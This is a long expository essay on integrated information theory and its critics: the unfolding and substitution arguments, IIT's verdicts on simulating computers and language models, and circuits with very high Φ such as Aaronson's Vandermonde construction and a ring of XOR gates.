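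A theory can avoid the risk by tying its predictions to the reports. If a theory implies that a system is conscious whenever it acts conscious, no substitute can produce a mismatch, but neither can any experiment, so the theory is untestable. Hoel suspects that some functionalist theories are untestable for this reason. He cites Daniel Dennett's view that the global availability of information in the brain is consciousness, rather than its cause. Hoel argues that since the same information also produces the report, the prediction and the inference would always match. This may be unfair to global workspace theorists, because a brain could in principle make information widely available without its owner reporting it, and a researcher could look for that.

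In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replied to Kleiner and Hoel with a proof that no substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel argues against this line of reply that if a theory's predictions must change whenever the inferences do, the theory avoids refutation only by becoming untestable.

| Relation between predictions and reports | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
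| Either can change without the other | IIT, recurrent processing theory | A substitute refutes the theory |
| They always change together | Behaviourism | No experiment can refute the theory |
| They can differ now, but the difference may show in later behaviour | Hoel's proposal about learning | The theory may be testable |

Hoel's proposal relies on the fact that people can learn something without showing it straight away. Two people might answer identically in today's experiment even though one has learned something that will change their answers next week. A theory based on learning could make different predictions about them now, and some possible test would still bear on that difference. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues make a similar claim for plasticity in the published version of their paper.

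The layered copy is a problem here too, because it behaves as though it learns but its connections never change. The copy is a substitute that refutes any theory requiring connections to change physically. If a theory instead counts the copy as learning because its responses change with experience, the theory depends on behaviour over a longer period and comes close to the kind Hoel calls untestable.

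The substitution argument has a gap. It treats a report as equally good evidence whatever system produces it, which leaves only the options that either all inferences from reports are wrong or the theory is false. But a report of seeing a cat might be reliable when a woman makes it and unreliable when a feedforward machine does. In Kleiner and Hoel's terms, researchers could base their inference on both the report and the fact that the subject has a human brain. A feedforward machine would then no longer be a valid substitute.

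Hoel acknowledges this reply but calls it debatable. He allows that we might reasonably keep an otherwise successful theory that implied plants are slightly conscious, because our inferences about plants are so weak. He considers unfolding a more serious problem because it makes nearly all of a theory's predictions conflict with our inferences at once. But these conflicts all depend on trusting the copies' reports, and a good reason to distrust one feedforward machine's reports applies equally to the rest.

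### The same states in the same order

One might distrust the copy because it goes through different steps from the original or needs many more units. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Jake Hanson and Sara Walker remove both differences. For the eight-coin tollbooth, they describe two three-unit circuits whose states correspond exactly.

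Two ways of counting to eight show how this is possible. In the table, 1 means a unit is on and 0 means it is off.

| Coins | One-way counter | Looped counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

The eighth coin returns both counters to 000, which opens the gate. In the one-way counter, the right-hand unit changes with every coin, the middle unit changes if the right-hand one was on, and the left-hand unit changes if both of the others were on. Each unit's next state also depends on its current one, but influence between units runs only from right to left, so φ for the three together is zero. In the looped counter, every unit affects both of the others. For instance, the right-hand unit is on after a coin only if the other two were in the same state beforehand. Every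 cut between the units removes some influence, so φ can be above zero. Hanson and Walker assigned the states of their own looped circuit at random and found that Φ, as they calculated it, was above zero in every state.

We can describe these machines in two ways. The first description covers only the cycle of eight states and which state opens the gate, and the machines are identical under it. The second specifies which units are on in each state and how the units depend on one another. IIT's predictions depend on the second description. Hanson and Walker argue that if we judge consciousness by the first description, IIT is already false, because its predictions differ for identical machines. If we judge by the second, they argue, IIT can't fail, because we use the same facts to make the prediction and to check it.

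They also accuse IIT's defenders of switching between the two. For experimental support, the defenders rely on sleep and self-report, which don't depend on how a machine represents its states. But they call a feedforward system a zombie based on its wiring, disregarding its behaviour.

IIT's defenders can reply that the second description records physical facts about a circuit, not just a choice of labels, since anyone could check with a voltmeter which units are on and which affect which. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents the disagreement as one about levels of description. Many functionalists hold that consciousness stays the same as long as the algorithm does, while IIT's defenders hold that it stays the same as long as the more detailed pattern of causes and effects does.

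It isn't obvious where the algorithm ends and the details begin. The state of the tollbooth's left-hand unit is a detail to someone who thinks of the tollbooth as a counter, but essential to someone who thinks of it as three parts that control one another. Hanson and Walker's circuits don't show which view describes the tollbooth at the right level.

### Starting with people

Consciousness research began with people who already knew they were conscious. Someone with a toothache knows about the pain without watching their own behaviour. We trust other people's reports partly because we know what it is like to give such a report truthfully, and partly because their brains are similar to ours. A feedforward brain would lack that similarity, which is a principled reason to treat its reports differently. This also answers the charge of switching, since researchers can use reports to test a theory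 in people and wiring to extend it to other systems.

Albantakis, Negro, Tsuchiya and Usher all defended versions of this reply. In her 2025 chapter on toy models, Albantakis says that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report what they experience. She says that finding the brain activity that accompanies consciousness in these adults wouldn't tell us about infants, other animals or machines, which may lack the same mechanisms, so we need a theory with general principles. She proposes to judge such a theory by how much it explains, how precise, simple and consistent it is, and whether it makes testable predictions.

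In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) propose that researchers use neural, behavioural and first-person evidence together, and for now test theories only on humans. They think the unfolding argument goes wrong by restricting the evidence instead of the range of systems tested. They defend IIT and recurrent processing theory only as hypotheses that deserve a test.

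Usher and colleagues also argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because it would put much of functionalism outside science along with IIT. A functionalist defines a headache partly by its relations to other mental states, such as the wish to lie down, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a system has those states. They compare the argument to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the population of China simulates a brain by telephone, with each person acting as one neuron. Many people doubt that the population as a whole would taste ice cream. Most functionalists keep their theory despite this doubt, and some reply that the population would have the experience.

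Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, agree with their critics that the dispute is mainly about whether private experience can support a theory. They argue that it can't, for two reasons. First, science depends on measurement, and researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. Second, scientists are supposed to support their theories with data instead of declaring that they have access to the truth without it.

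Both points count against settling the question by introspection alone. They count less against Albantakis and Usher, who use introspection to explain why human reports are worth measuring and then rely on the measurements. Herzog and colleagues also trust human reports, so they need a reason to, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't appeal to what people know about their own experience.

Their other objection is harder to answer. On their reading of IIT, a robot could smell coffee constantly, whatever it said it perceived, much like the system that reports a cat while it smells ham. They conclude that under IIT, experience has no effect on what a system reports, a view they call "dissociative epiphenomenalism". But IIT's axioms come from people's descriptions of their own experience. If IIT implies that such descriptions are untrustworthy, it undermines its own axioms. The philosopher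 Matthias Michel makes this point in the title of a blog post, *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)* (2021). A feedforward copy of Tononi would presumably write the same papers and list the same axioms, although according to IIT it would never have had an experience.

The axioms could still be well founded in Tononi's own case. A witness isn't unreliable just because a recording can repeat her testimony without having seen anything. If the structure that IIT identifies with a person's experience helps to produce the report, then the experience does too, even though a different mechanism could have produced the same words. But IIT lacks an explanation of why the structure inside a complex should lead people to describe it accurately. Such an explanation would have to show how people's beliefs about their experience depend on the complex. Behaviour alone can't show this,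 because a feedforward copy could behave the same way without the complex.

Extending the theory from people to other systems is also less secure than the first-person reply suggests. Healthy human brains have both feedback loops and the functions that a feedforward brain would share, so evidence that these brains are conscious fits both the claim that loops matter and the claim that only the functions matter. People can be certain that they are conscious without knowing which of their physical features is responsible.

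### Which premise carries the argument

The premise that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent survives the objection about plasticity if it includes a time limit. The premise that behaviour can't distinguish two systems that behave identically is true almost by definition. The argument therefore depends mostly on the ban on brain measurements. A modest ban requires researchers to check a brain measure against reports before they rely on it. That is reasonable, but it still lets them test IIT in people. Only a stronger ban would put the whole theory outside science, and Kleiner is right that Doerig and colleagues haven't justified one.

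The unfolding argument doesn't refute IIT either. It would have to show that a feedforward copy is conscious, and the only evidence it offers is the copy's behaviour. IIT's defenders have reason to distrust this evidence when it comes from a system so unlike the people in whom they learned to trust it. But the argument does limit what they can establish, because no behavioural experiment could confirm that the copy is unconscious, and even repeated success for IIT in human brains wouldn't directly prove it. Strong IIT makes claims about every kind of system, so much of it must rest on extrapolation.

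The same limit applies to other theories, unless they equate consciousness with outward behaviour. Herzog and Doerig, two of the argument's original proponents, have since made a similar complaint about a functionalist account. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, they object that a system could carry out the functions that Stephen Fleming and Michel associate with consciousness, such as checking which perceptions are real, without being conscious. Functionalists who say that the feedforward brain is conscious and defenders of IIT who say that it isn't are extrapolating from the same human evidence.

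## A computer that simulates an integrated network

Nobody will ever build an unfolded brain. Someone who wanted to simulate a brain would use an ordinary computer, which isn't feedforward. Each memory cell keeps its value by feeding it back to itself, and the result of one calculation becomes the input to the next. IIT's implications for computers therefore don't follow simply from its implications for feedforward networks. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked them out for a very small computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*.

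### Four units and 117 units

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer programmed to simulate a target network of four on/off units, called P, Q, R and S, which influence one another and form a single complex. The computer is made of 117 similar units. Its data registers hold the current state of the simulated P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold a program that specifies which state comes next. A selector looks up the next state, buffer units store it, and a clock lets it into the data registers. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target. Apart from this delay, the data registers go through the same states as the target, in the same order, for as long as both run.

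A computer that simulates two units needs a table with four rows. The table below shows two programs for it. The first simulates the earlier loop, in which A and B copy each other. The second simulates Hanson and Walker's pair, in which A is the AND gate and B is the OR gate.

| Registers now | Next state, copying program | Next state, AND/OR program |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 |
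| 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the registers hold 10 and the copying program is loaded, the selector finds the third row and sends 01 to the registers. The stored table affects the registers, but the registers never change it. Cutting the machine in the direction from registers to table therefore loses nothing, so the machine as a whole has a φ of zero, although the loop it simulates has a φ of 2 ibits.

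Findlay and colleagues' computer also has a φ of zero as a whole. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6, while the target has a high Φ for its size. A brute-force calculation would have been impossible, because 117 on/off units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states. But computers of this design have bottlenecks, points that many signals must pass through. Marshall and colleagues explain that these allow shortcuts in the calculation. The bottlenecks are also part of the reason no large complex forms.

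Since IIT requires finding the scale of description with the highest φ, the researchers also had to consider larger units, such as a whole register treated as one unit over several updates. They report that the computer doesn't reproduce the target's causal structure at these scales either.

### Why the program makes no difference

Loading a new program changes the values in a computer's memory but not its wiring. Because φ depends on a system's current state as well as its wiring, a new program could still change the computer's φ. The researchers therefore simulated a second target, whose four units follow Rule 110, a simple rule that sets each unit's next state based on its own current state and its neighbours' states. This target has a very different causal structure from the first. The computer simulated it just as faithfully, but still consisted of small complexes much like the earlier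 ones.

In principle, engineers could enlarge the same design until it simulated every neuron in a human brain. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, such a computer could reproduce our behaviour without our experience. Tononi and Koch had compared this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

Extrapolating from 117 units to a modern processor is a large step. Tononi and Koch wrote only that they "suspect" a computer would break down into many tiny complexes, partly because each element of a digital circuit connects to few others. Marshall and colleagues now state that standard digital architectures don't support a complex with high Φ. Nobody has calculated φ for a commercial chip, and few connections per element can't be a sufficient reason for the breakdown, since IIT assigns high values to some grids in which each gate has only a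 few. But this extrapolation is safer than the one from toy models to the cerebellum, because engineers have complete wiring diagrams of their chips and can look for the bottlenecks.

The conclusion applies to computers whose hardware is organised in a particular way, not to all silicon hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The obvious candidates are neuromorphic chips, in which many artificial neurons work in parallel and send signals directly to one another. Marshall and colleagues plan to model such a chip while it simulates a small target. They allow that the chip might have no meaningful causal structure of its own, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that matches the target's. So under IIT, even a simulation on brain-like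 hardware may not have the experience of the thing it simulates.

### The functionalist objection

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma reply to arguments like the one about the star. They argue that if consciousness depends on how a system's states bring about one another, a machine that really has this organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. A simulated storm is different because wetness requires water, so the storm doesn't make anything wet. They accept that matching behaviour isn't enough, and that the machine's internal states must also respond to interference in the right way. Anyone who denies that a machine that meets these conditions is conscious must identify the structure it lacks.

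IIT's defenders can point out that in the target, P acts on the other units directly, while in the computer everything passes through a shared selector. But suppose we flip the register that stands for P just before the selector reads it. Eight updates later, the registers will hold the state that the target would have reached if we had flipped P itself. So a functionalist can fairly say that the registers influence one another as the target's units do, and that this is a physical fact about the computer.

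IIT's answer depends on its rule that a group of small units can act as one larger unit only if the group is itself integrated. Marshall and colleagues say this rules out building an integrated whole from parts that lack integration. They report that the computer's units, by this standard, don't correspond to the function it performs. A functionalist who doubts IIT's axioms has little reason to accept the standard, so the calculation shows what follows from IIT but gives functionalists no independent reason to change their minds.

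Michael Cerullo's objection in *The Problem with Phi* starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with tiny robots that do the same job, and the person behaves normally throughout. If the final system is unconscious, then either experience vanished when a particular neuron was replaced, which seems absurd, or it faded gradually while the person went on describing it as vivid. In another version, someone switches repeatedly between neurons and robots, and the person's experiences come and go, but the person cannot mention it.

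Robots that signalled to one another exactly as the neurons did might preserve the brain's causal structure, in which case IIT needn't imply that consciousness fades. Cerullo therefore has the robots send their signals by radio to an ordinary digital computer, which does all the calculations and controls each robot. IIT then implies that the person's consciousness disappears.

Cerullo thinks the person would notice the change but be unable to act on it. This doesn't follow, because IIT's defenders can say that as the complex shrinks, there is less and less of a subject to notice anything. They can also accept a sudden change, since under the exclusion postulate a tiny alteration can give a different set of units the highest φ, and the old complex then ceases to exist. It is still hard to accept that a person could be badly wrong about a vivid present experience while thinking as clearly as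 ever. The case of the patient with the feedforward implant raised the same difficulty.

### Language models

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with many layers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Signals pass only from the first layer to the last, so each pass through the network is feedforward. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so writing a sentence involves a loop.

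IIT applies to the physical machine rather than the program, so neither the feedforward pass nor the loop determines whether the theory counts a language model as conscious. Hoel writes that transformers are provably feedforward and have zero integrated information. That would settle the question for a machine with a separate physical unit for every artificial neuron. But in a data centre, the same circuits calculate one layer after another, and those circuits contain many loops. IIT's answer depends on the circuits, and would probably be much the same if they were running a recurrent network or a weather forecast.

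According to *AI and Consciousness*, IIT implies that some current AI systems are already at least slightly conscious. This claim is compatible with Findlay and colleagues' result if it is about tiny complexes in the hardware. But if a data centre divides into small complexes as their computer did, none of them would be the language model or experience the conversation.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* contrasts how IIT and recurrent processing theory treat simulated feedback. A serial computer that simulates feedback doesn't have the causal power that IIT requires, but the simulation may be enough for recurrent processing theory if that theory is about an algorithm. Even then, it isn't clear that language models qualify. In a typical language model, the only route from the last layer back to the first is the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits per pass with a vocabulary of 100,000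 tokens. This loop adds tokens to the text but can't change how the model processed the earlier ones.

Workspace theorists ask different questions. In a commentary on research at the AI company Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare a language model's functional architecture with that of conscious processing in people. They find that the two are close, but urge caution because the model differs in its anatomy and sense of self, and lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. They don't need to know how the chips are wired to make these comparisons.

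### Hoel's argument against conscious language models

Hoel also concludes that today's language models are unconscious, but he doesn't rely on IIT, which he considers refuted. He applies the substitution argument to a chain of three systems that give the same output for every input: a language model, a feedforward network with a single hidden layer, and a giant table of inputs and outputs.

Hoel argues that no informative theory could count the table as conscious. The table has almost no internal activity, so a theory could count it as conscious only on the basis of its input-output behaviour, which would make the theory untestable. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table must rely on something lost along the chain, such as the model's many layers. Hoel considers such a theory refuted, because its prediction changes along the chain while the behaviour doesn't.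 He concludes that if every theory that attributes consciousness to the model is either refuted or uninformative, the model isn't conscious.

He extends the argument to theories about algorithms by replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. A theory that treats the two programs differently has the same mismatch. To avoid this, a theory must always treat them alike, which makes it a theory about the function rather than the algorithm.

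Hoel thinks his argument doesn't apply to people because their brains keep learning, while a deployed language model has fixed connections. He also stresses that the substitutes for a language model are well defined and that known methods could produce them, at least in principle. One substitute, a lookup table, would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows for a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. His argument doesn't rule out consciousness during training, when the connections change, and he doesn't claim that adding continual learning to a model would make it conscious.

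The argument assumes that a true, falsifiable theory of consciousness exists. Hoel acknowledges this, but without that assumption he has shown only that nobody could test whether a language model is conscious. The argument also treats identical outputs as equally good evidence of consciousness whatever produces them, and we have less reason to accept this for a giant lookup table than for almost any other system.

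The contrast with people depends on where we draw the system's boundary. When a user types "yes", a chatbot will reply differently if it has just offered a recipe than if it has just offered to delete a file. Hoel doesn't count this as learning, because the model reprocesses the whole conversation each time. But if we count the stored conversation as part of the system, the chatbot learns by Hoel's own standard. He could insist that only the network counts, but then he needs a reason to treat memory as part of the system in people but not in chatbots.

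### The *Nature* article and Fleming's reply

In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that researchers should assume by default that AI isn't conscious and shouldn't be treated as if it were. *Unconscious by default* (Fleming, 2026) quotes their conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. In Fleming's summary, they distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge computational functionalism, and appeal to theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is physically organised.

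Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. IIT has no such requirement. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the property that matters in IIT as neither computational nor distinctively biological. Seth and Tononi can agree about today's computers, but the prediction that silicon-based AI won't become conscious fits Seth's view better. Under IIT, the outcome would depend on whether engineers kept building computers in the usual way.

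Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies how people monitor their own minds, mainly criticises the article's distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He argues that the article defines intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Any ability an AI system displayed would count only as more intelligence, however closely it resembled consciousness in people. He objects that this rules out AI consciousness by argument instead of experiment. Research on human consciousness has advanced by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to functions such as making information widely available and monitoring one's own mental states. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might need biology while planning and imagination don't. He adds that if biology does turn out to provide some crucial function, engineers might one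 day reproduce it in silicon.

Fleming's criticism is right about behavioural tests, since under IIT no conversation with a chatbot could show that it was conscious. But IIT doesn't rule out conscious AI in advance. Whether an AI is conscious under IIT depends on its hardware, which researchers can examine, and the conclusion would change if they found a chip with a large complex. Fleming and Tononi disagree more deeply about whether experiments on people have shown that physical organisation matters in its own right, or only that it supports the functions that accompany consciousness.

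## Simple circuits with more integrated information than a brain

Under IIT, a computer that talks like a person may have almost no experience. Critics have also looked for the opposite, a circuit that does something trivial but has a huge amount of integrated information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the best-known example in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). His circuit multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers. He calculated that a large enough version would have more integrated information than a human brain could have.

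Aaronson accepted that high integrated information might be one of several conditions for consciousness and a decent guide to which parts of the brain matter, but he denied that it is enough on its own.

### The measure Aaronson used

Aaronson used Tononi's 2004 definition of Φ. We divide the system into two parts, A and B. To find out how much A can affect B, we hold B's present values fixed, set the units in A at random, and let the system take one step. The effective information from A to B is the entropy of the values that appear in B, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify them. If A makes no difference to B, the same values appear every time and the effective information is zero. We then do the same from B to A and add the two results.

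To find the weakest cut, we divide each cut's total by the size of the smaller part and choose the cut with the lowest result. Φ is that cut's total before the division. *Measuring Integrated Information* explains that the smaller part limits how much information two parts can share. Without the division, we would nearly always choose a cut that separates a single unit from the rest, because a single unit can't send or receive much.

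### Two units that count to five

Suppose a system has two units, each holding a whole number from 0 to 4. The units do arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 makes 2. If the units hold x₁ and x₂, at the next step the first holds x₁ + x₂ and the second holds x₁ + 2x₂. We can write this rule as a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

If the second unit holds 3, its next value will be x₁ + 6 modulo 5, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0 as x₁ runs from 0 to 4. These five results are equally likely, so the first unit sends the second log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The second unit sends the first 2.32 bits for the same reason. Two units can be divided in only one way, so Φ is 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits, which is also the most information that two such units can hold.

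### The Vandermonde matrix and its tied cuts

Aaronson's general example uses a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row lists the powers of one number. For four units, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4, 8), (1, 3, 9, 27) and (1, 4, 16, 64). The units do arithmetic modulo a prime p.

If p is large enough, every part of this matrix passes on as much information as its size allows. This can fail when p is small. Modulo 5, for example, 16 leaves a remainder of 1, so the first and fourth rows match in their first and third columns. Those two units therefore respond identically to changes in the first and third inputs. With a suitable p, the effective information in each direction is log₂ p times the number of units in the smaller part. A randomly chosen matrix will probably have this property too if p is large.

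Adding both directions and dividing by the size of the smaller part gives 2 log₂ p for every cut, so all the cuts tie. Before division, however, the totals range from 2 log₂ p for cutting off a single unit to n log₂ p for cutting a system of n units in half. Aaronson found no rule for choosing between tied cuts and concluded that Φ was undefined for this system.

Balduzzi and Tononi had a rule for such ties in their 2008 version of the measure, which was to take the cut with the lowest total. That rule would give this system a Φ of only 2 log₂ p, however many units it had. IIT 4.0 does the opposite and takes the highest total, which here would be n log₂ p. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the system has a tiny amount of integrated information or the maximum.

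### Repeating the rows

Aaronson avoided the tie by using only the first half of the rows and repeating each one. With four units, the first two follow (1, 1, 1, 1) and the last two follow (1, 2, 4, 8), which is (1, 2, 4, 3) modulo 5. This system is small enough to check by hand, and arithmetic modulo 5 no longer causes a problem.

| Cut | Total, in bits | Total divided by size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|
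| Units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| Units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| Units 1 and 4 from units 2 and 3 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| Any one unit from the other three | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The first cut keeps each pair of identical units together. The second unit in a pair always repeats the first, so a pair receives only 2.32 bits from the other side instead of twice that. The first cut therefore scores lower than any other, and Φ is 4.64 bits.

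The same thing happens in larger systems if n is a multiple of 4. The weakest cut divides the system in half and separates no identical pair. Each half then contains n/4 different rows and receives (n/4) log₂ p bits. Adding the two directions gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system can hold.

Aaronson called this repair ironic because he had secured a high Φ by making the system less integrated. The duplicate rows reduce the information that crosses one cut, so the formula selects that cut, where the total is still large. He took this as a sign that the definition isn't robust. The criticism seems fair, and it still partly applies to IIT 4.0, which also uses one number to choose the weakest cut and reports another.

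If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is treated as a single on/off unit, the brain's Φ can't exceed 86 billion bits by the 2004 measure. In Aaronson's system p must be larger than n, so with five billion units each one holds at least 32 bits, and just over five billion units would be enough to reach that limit. Aaronson suggested 10¹⁴ units, which he thought existing computers could manage. But IIT applies to hardware, so someone would have to build the circuit itself, because a computer that only calculated the matrix wouldn't have the matrix's Φ.

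### Error-correcting codes and expander graphs

Engineers had used this kind of matrix for decades before Aaronson wrote. Multiplying a list of numbers by it means treating the numbers as the coefficients of a formula and working out the formula's value at several points. For example, to send the numbers 3 and 4, we can treat them as the line 3 + 4t and send its values at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which modulo 5 are 2, 1, 0 and 4. If any two of these values get lost, the receiver can work out the line from the other two. This is the idea behind Reed–Solomon codes, which allow a scratched CD or DVD to play normally.

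The code works because it spreads each part of the message over all the values sent. This spreading also gives the matrix its high Φ, but it has no obvious connection to intelligence.

Aaronson argued that sparse wiring can spread information almost as well as wiring in which every unit takes input from all the others. He was replying to the objection that no real circuit could be wired so densely, since a real logic gate has only a few connections. Engineers use low-density parity-check codes, in which each output depends on only a few inputs but every large set of outputs depends heavily on every large set of inputs.

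Such circuits are based on expander graphs. Suppose a network has n gates on the left and n on the right, with wires between them. It is an expander if any group of k gates on the left connects to noticeably more than k gates on the right, unless it already connects to all of them. For instance, any group of 100 might connect to at least 110. No large group of gates is nearly closed off from the rest, so the circuit has no obvious weak cut. Three wires per gate are enough, and connecting them at random usually works.

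Aaronson recounts that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant once made a similar mistake about integration. In the 1970s, Valiant conjectured that any function that mixes its inputs this thoroughly must need a large circuit. He later refuted the conjecture himself by finding highly connected networks whose size grew only in proportion to the number of inputs.

Expanders need a lot of room for their wires, which might limit how large a Φ they could have in practice. But Aaronson points out that the brain has the same problem. Most of its processing happens in grey matter near the surface, and much of the interior is wiring.

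Aaronson didn't calculate Φ for a sparse circuit. He thought the calculation would take some work because it would require ruling out lopsided cuts with lower scores, but he was confident of the result.

### Why a DVD player is not a counterexample

Aaronson joked that starting a DVD player doesn't light "the fire of consciousness". The player's decoder corrects damaged data from the disc and passes it on to the screen. If the decoder never feeds its output back, it is a feedforward system, and under versions of IIT since 2014, such systems have a φ of zero and so are not conscious.

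Aaronson's formula does not capture this difference because it treats the input and output values as successive states of the same units. In a one-way decoder, these values belong to different units, and the output units do not affect the input units.

In an update to his post, Aaronson suggested repeatedly feeding the result back in and multiplying again. If the two-unit system from earlier starts at (1, 0), it goes to (1, 1), then (2, 3), (0, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 0). The system now acts on itself, which is enough to give it a positive φ under IIT 4.0. The calculation is the same as for the loop of two copying units, except that noise leaves each unit a one in five chance of reaching the right value instead of one in two. φ is therefore log₂ 25 = 4.64 ibits, the same as under the 2004 measure.

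The counterexample therefore has to be a circuit built to act on itself. A real decoder chip contains loops, for example in its memory cells, but it would probably break up into small complexes, as Findlay and colleagues' simulated computer did.

### A ring of XOR gates under IIT 4.0

Aaronson's calculation didn't use the current formulas or show that his system was a complex in the current sense. Under the 2004 definition, a set of units counted as a complex unless it lay inside a larger set with a higher Φ, so a whole system with any Φ above zero qualified automatically. Under IIT 4.0, the whole must also have a higher φ than any of its parts.

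*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) filled both gaps with a different circuit, a ring of N on/off units. Each unit is an XOR gate that takes input from itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, so it switches on if an odd number of those three are on. Mayeux proved that if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the ring is a complex in every state. Language models wrote the formal proofs under his direction, and the program Lean checked every step.

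Requiring that N not be divisible by 3 ensures that the ring's present state determines its past. Suppose N is divisible by 3 and the units repeat the pattern on, on, off all the way round. Every gate then has exactly two active inputs, so all the units switch off. If all the units had been off to begin with, they would have stayed off, so the ring's present state can't tell us which of the two states came before. When N isn't divisible by 3, no two states lead to the same next state.

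Mayeux also proved that when every unit is on, the ring's structure integrated information is at least

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1,

where the brackets mean that we round N²/8 down to a whole number. For 20 units, N²/8 is 50, and the formula gives 2³⁰/40, or about 2.68 × 10⁷. For 40 units it gives 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The bound is negative for rings of up to 11 units, so it is informative only for larger ones.

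This is the sort of sparse circuit that Aaronson had in mind, with three inputs per gate at any size. But it isn't an expander, and he had expected circuits of this shape to score badly. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he estimated that by the older measure Φ grows in proportion to n for an expander and to √n for a square grid, and doesn't grow for a line of gates. Nor does it grow for the ring, whose Φ by the 2004 measure is 4 bits at any length.

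### Why φ stays small while Φ grows

φ depends on what a cut destroys, and a ring is easy to cut. If noise replaces one of an XOR gate's inputs, the gate's next state becomes a coin flip. This halves the probability of the ring's next state, which is a loss of 1 ibit. Mayeux proves that the backward calculation gives the same answer, so we can find the loss from any cut by counting the gates that lose an input.

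Suppose we divide a ring of 20 units into two arcs of ten and block all signals into one of them. Only the last two gates in that arc take input from outside it, so the loss is 2 ibits. The loss would be the same if the ring had two million units. The cut severs 10 × 10 = 100 possible connections, so its score is 2/100, or 0.02. Mayeux found a cut into three arcs that affects four gates but severs more than 200 possible connections, so its score is slightly lower. He proved that no cut affecting three gates or fewer can score as low. The ring's φ is therefore at least 4 ibits, and his inequalities also imply that it stays below 8 at any size.

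If we leave out one unit, the other 19 are easier to divide. The nine units just before the gap take only one input from the remaining ten, because their other outside inputs came from the missing unit. Blocking that input affects one gate and severs 9 × 10 = 90 possible connections, for a score of 1/90. There are 19 × 18 = 342 possible connections between the 19 units, so their φ can't exceed 342/90, or 3.8 ibits. Mayeux proves in the same way that every other part of the ring has a φ below 4. The whole ring has a slightly higher φ than any of these parts.

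Φ is a sum over the structure inside the complex, so a weak cut doesn't limit it. First we look for sets of units that have causes and effects their parts can't account for. In the ring, every arc of three or more units is such a set. Then we look for relations, which are groups of these sets whose causes or effects overlap on the same unit in the same state. Three arcs that all overlap on one unit form four relations (three pairs and one trio), and ten such arcs form 1,013.

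In the ring of 20, Mayeux's proof uses 81 arcs that all pass through one unit. They form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ relations. By his estimate, each relation adds at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so together they add more than 5 × 10¹⁶. His published formula gives a much lower number because it replaces 81 with 50 to keep the expression simple.

| Quantity | Ring of 20 | Ring of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ, Tononi's 2004 measure | 4 bits | 4 bits |
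| φs, IIT 4.0 | From 4 to below 8 ibits | From 4 to below 8 ibits |
| Φ, IIT 4.0, all units on | At least 2.68 × 10⁷ | At least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ |

In IIT 4.0, then, a system that only just qualifies as a single subject can still have an astronomical quantity of experience. Someone who finds the ring's Φ absurd might blame how the theory counts relations rather than its emphasis on integration.

### The upper bounds

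Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) had already shown, in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, that a system's φ can't exceed the number of possible connections between its units, which is N(N − 1) for N units. That limit is 380 for 20 units and 1,560 for 40, so the ring is far below the maximum.

Relations make the limit on Φ far higher. Three units have seven non-empty subsets, which can form up to 127 relations, counting the relation a subset forms with itself when its cause and effect overlap. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's upper bound grows in proportion to N² × 2^(2^N). For 20 units, that is a number with about 316,000 digits, while Mayeux's lower bound for the ring has eight digits.

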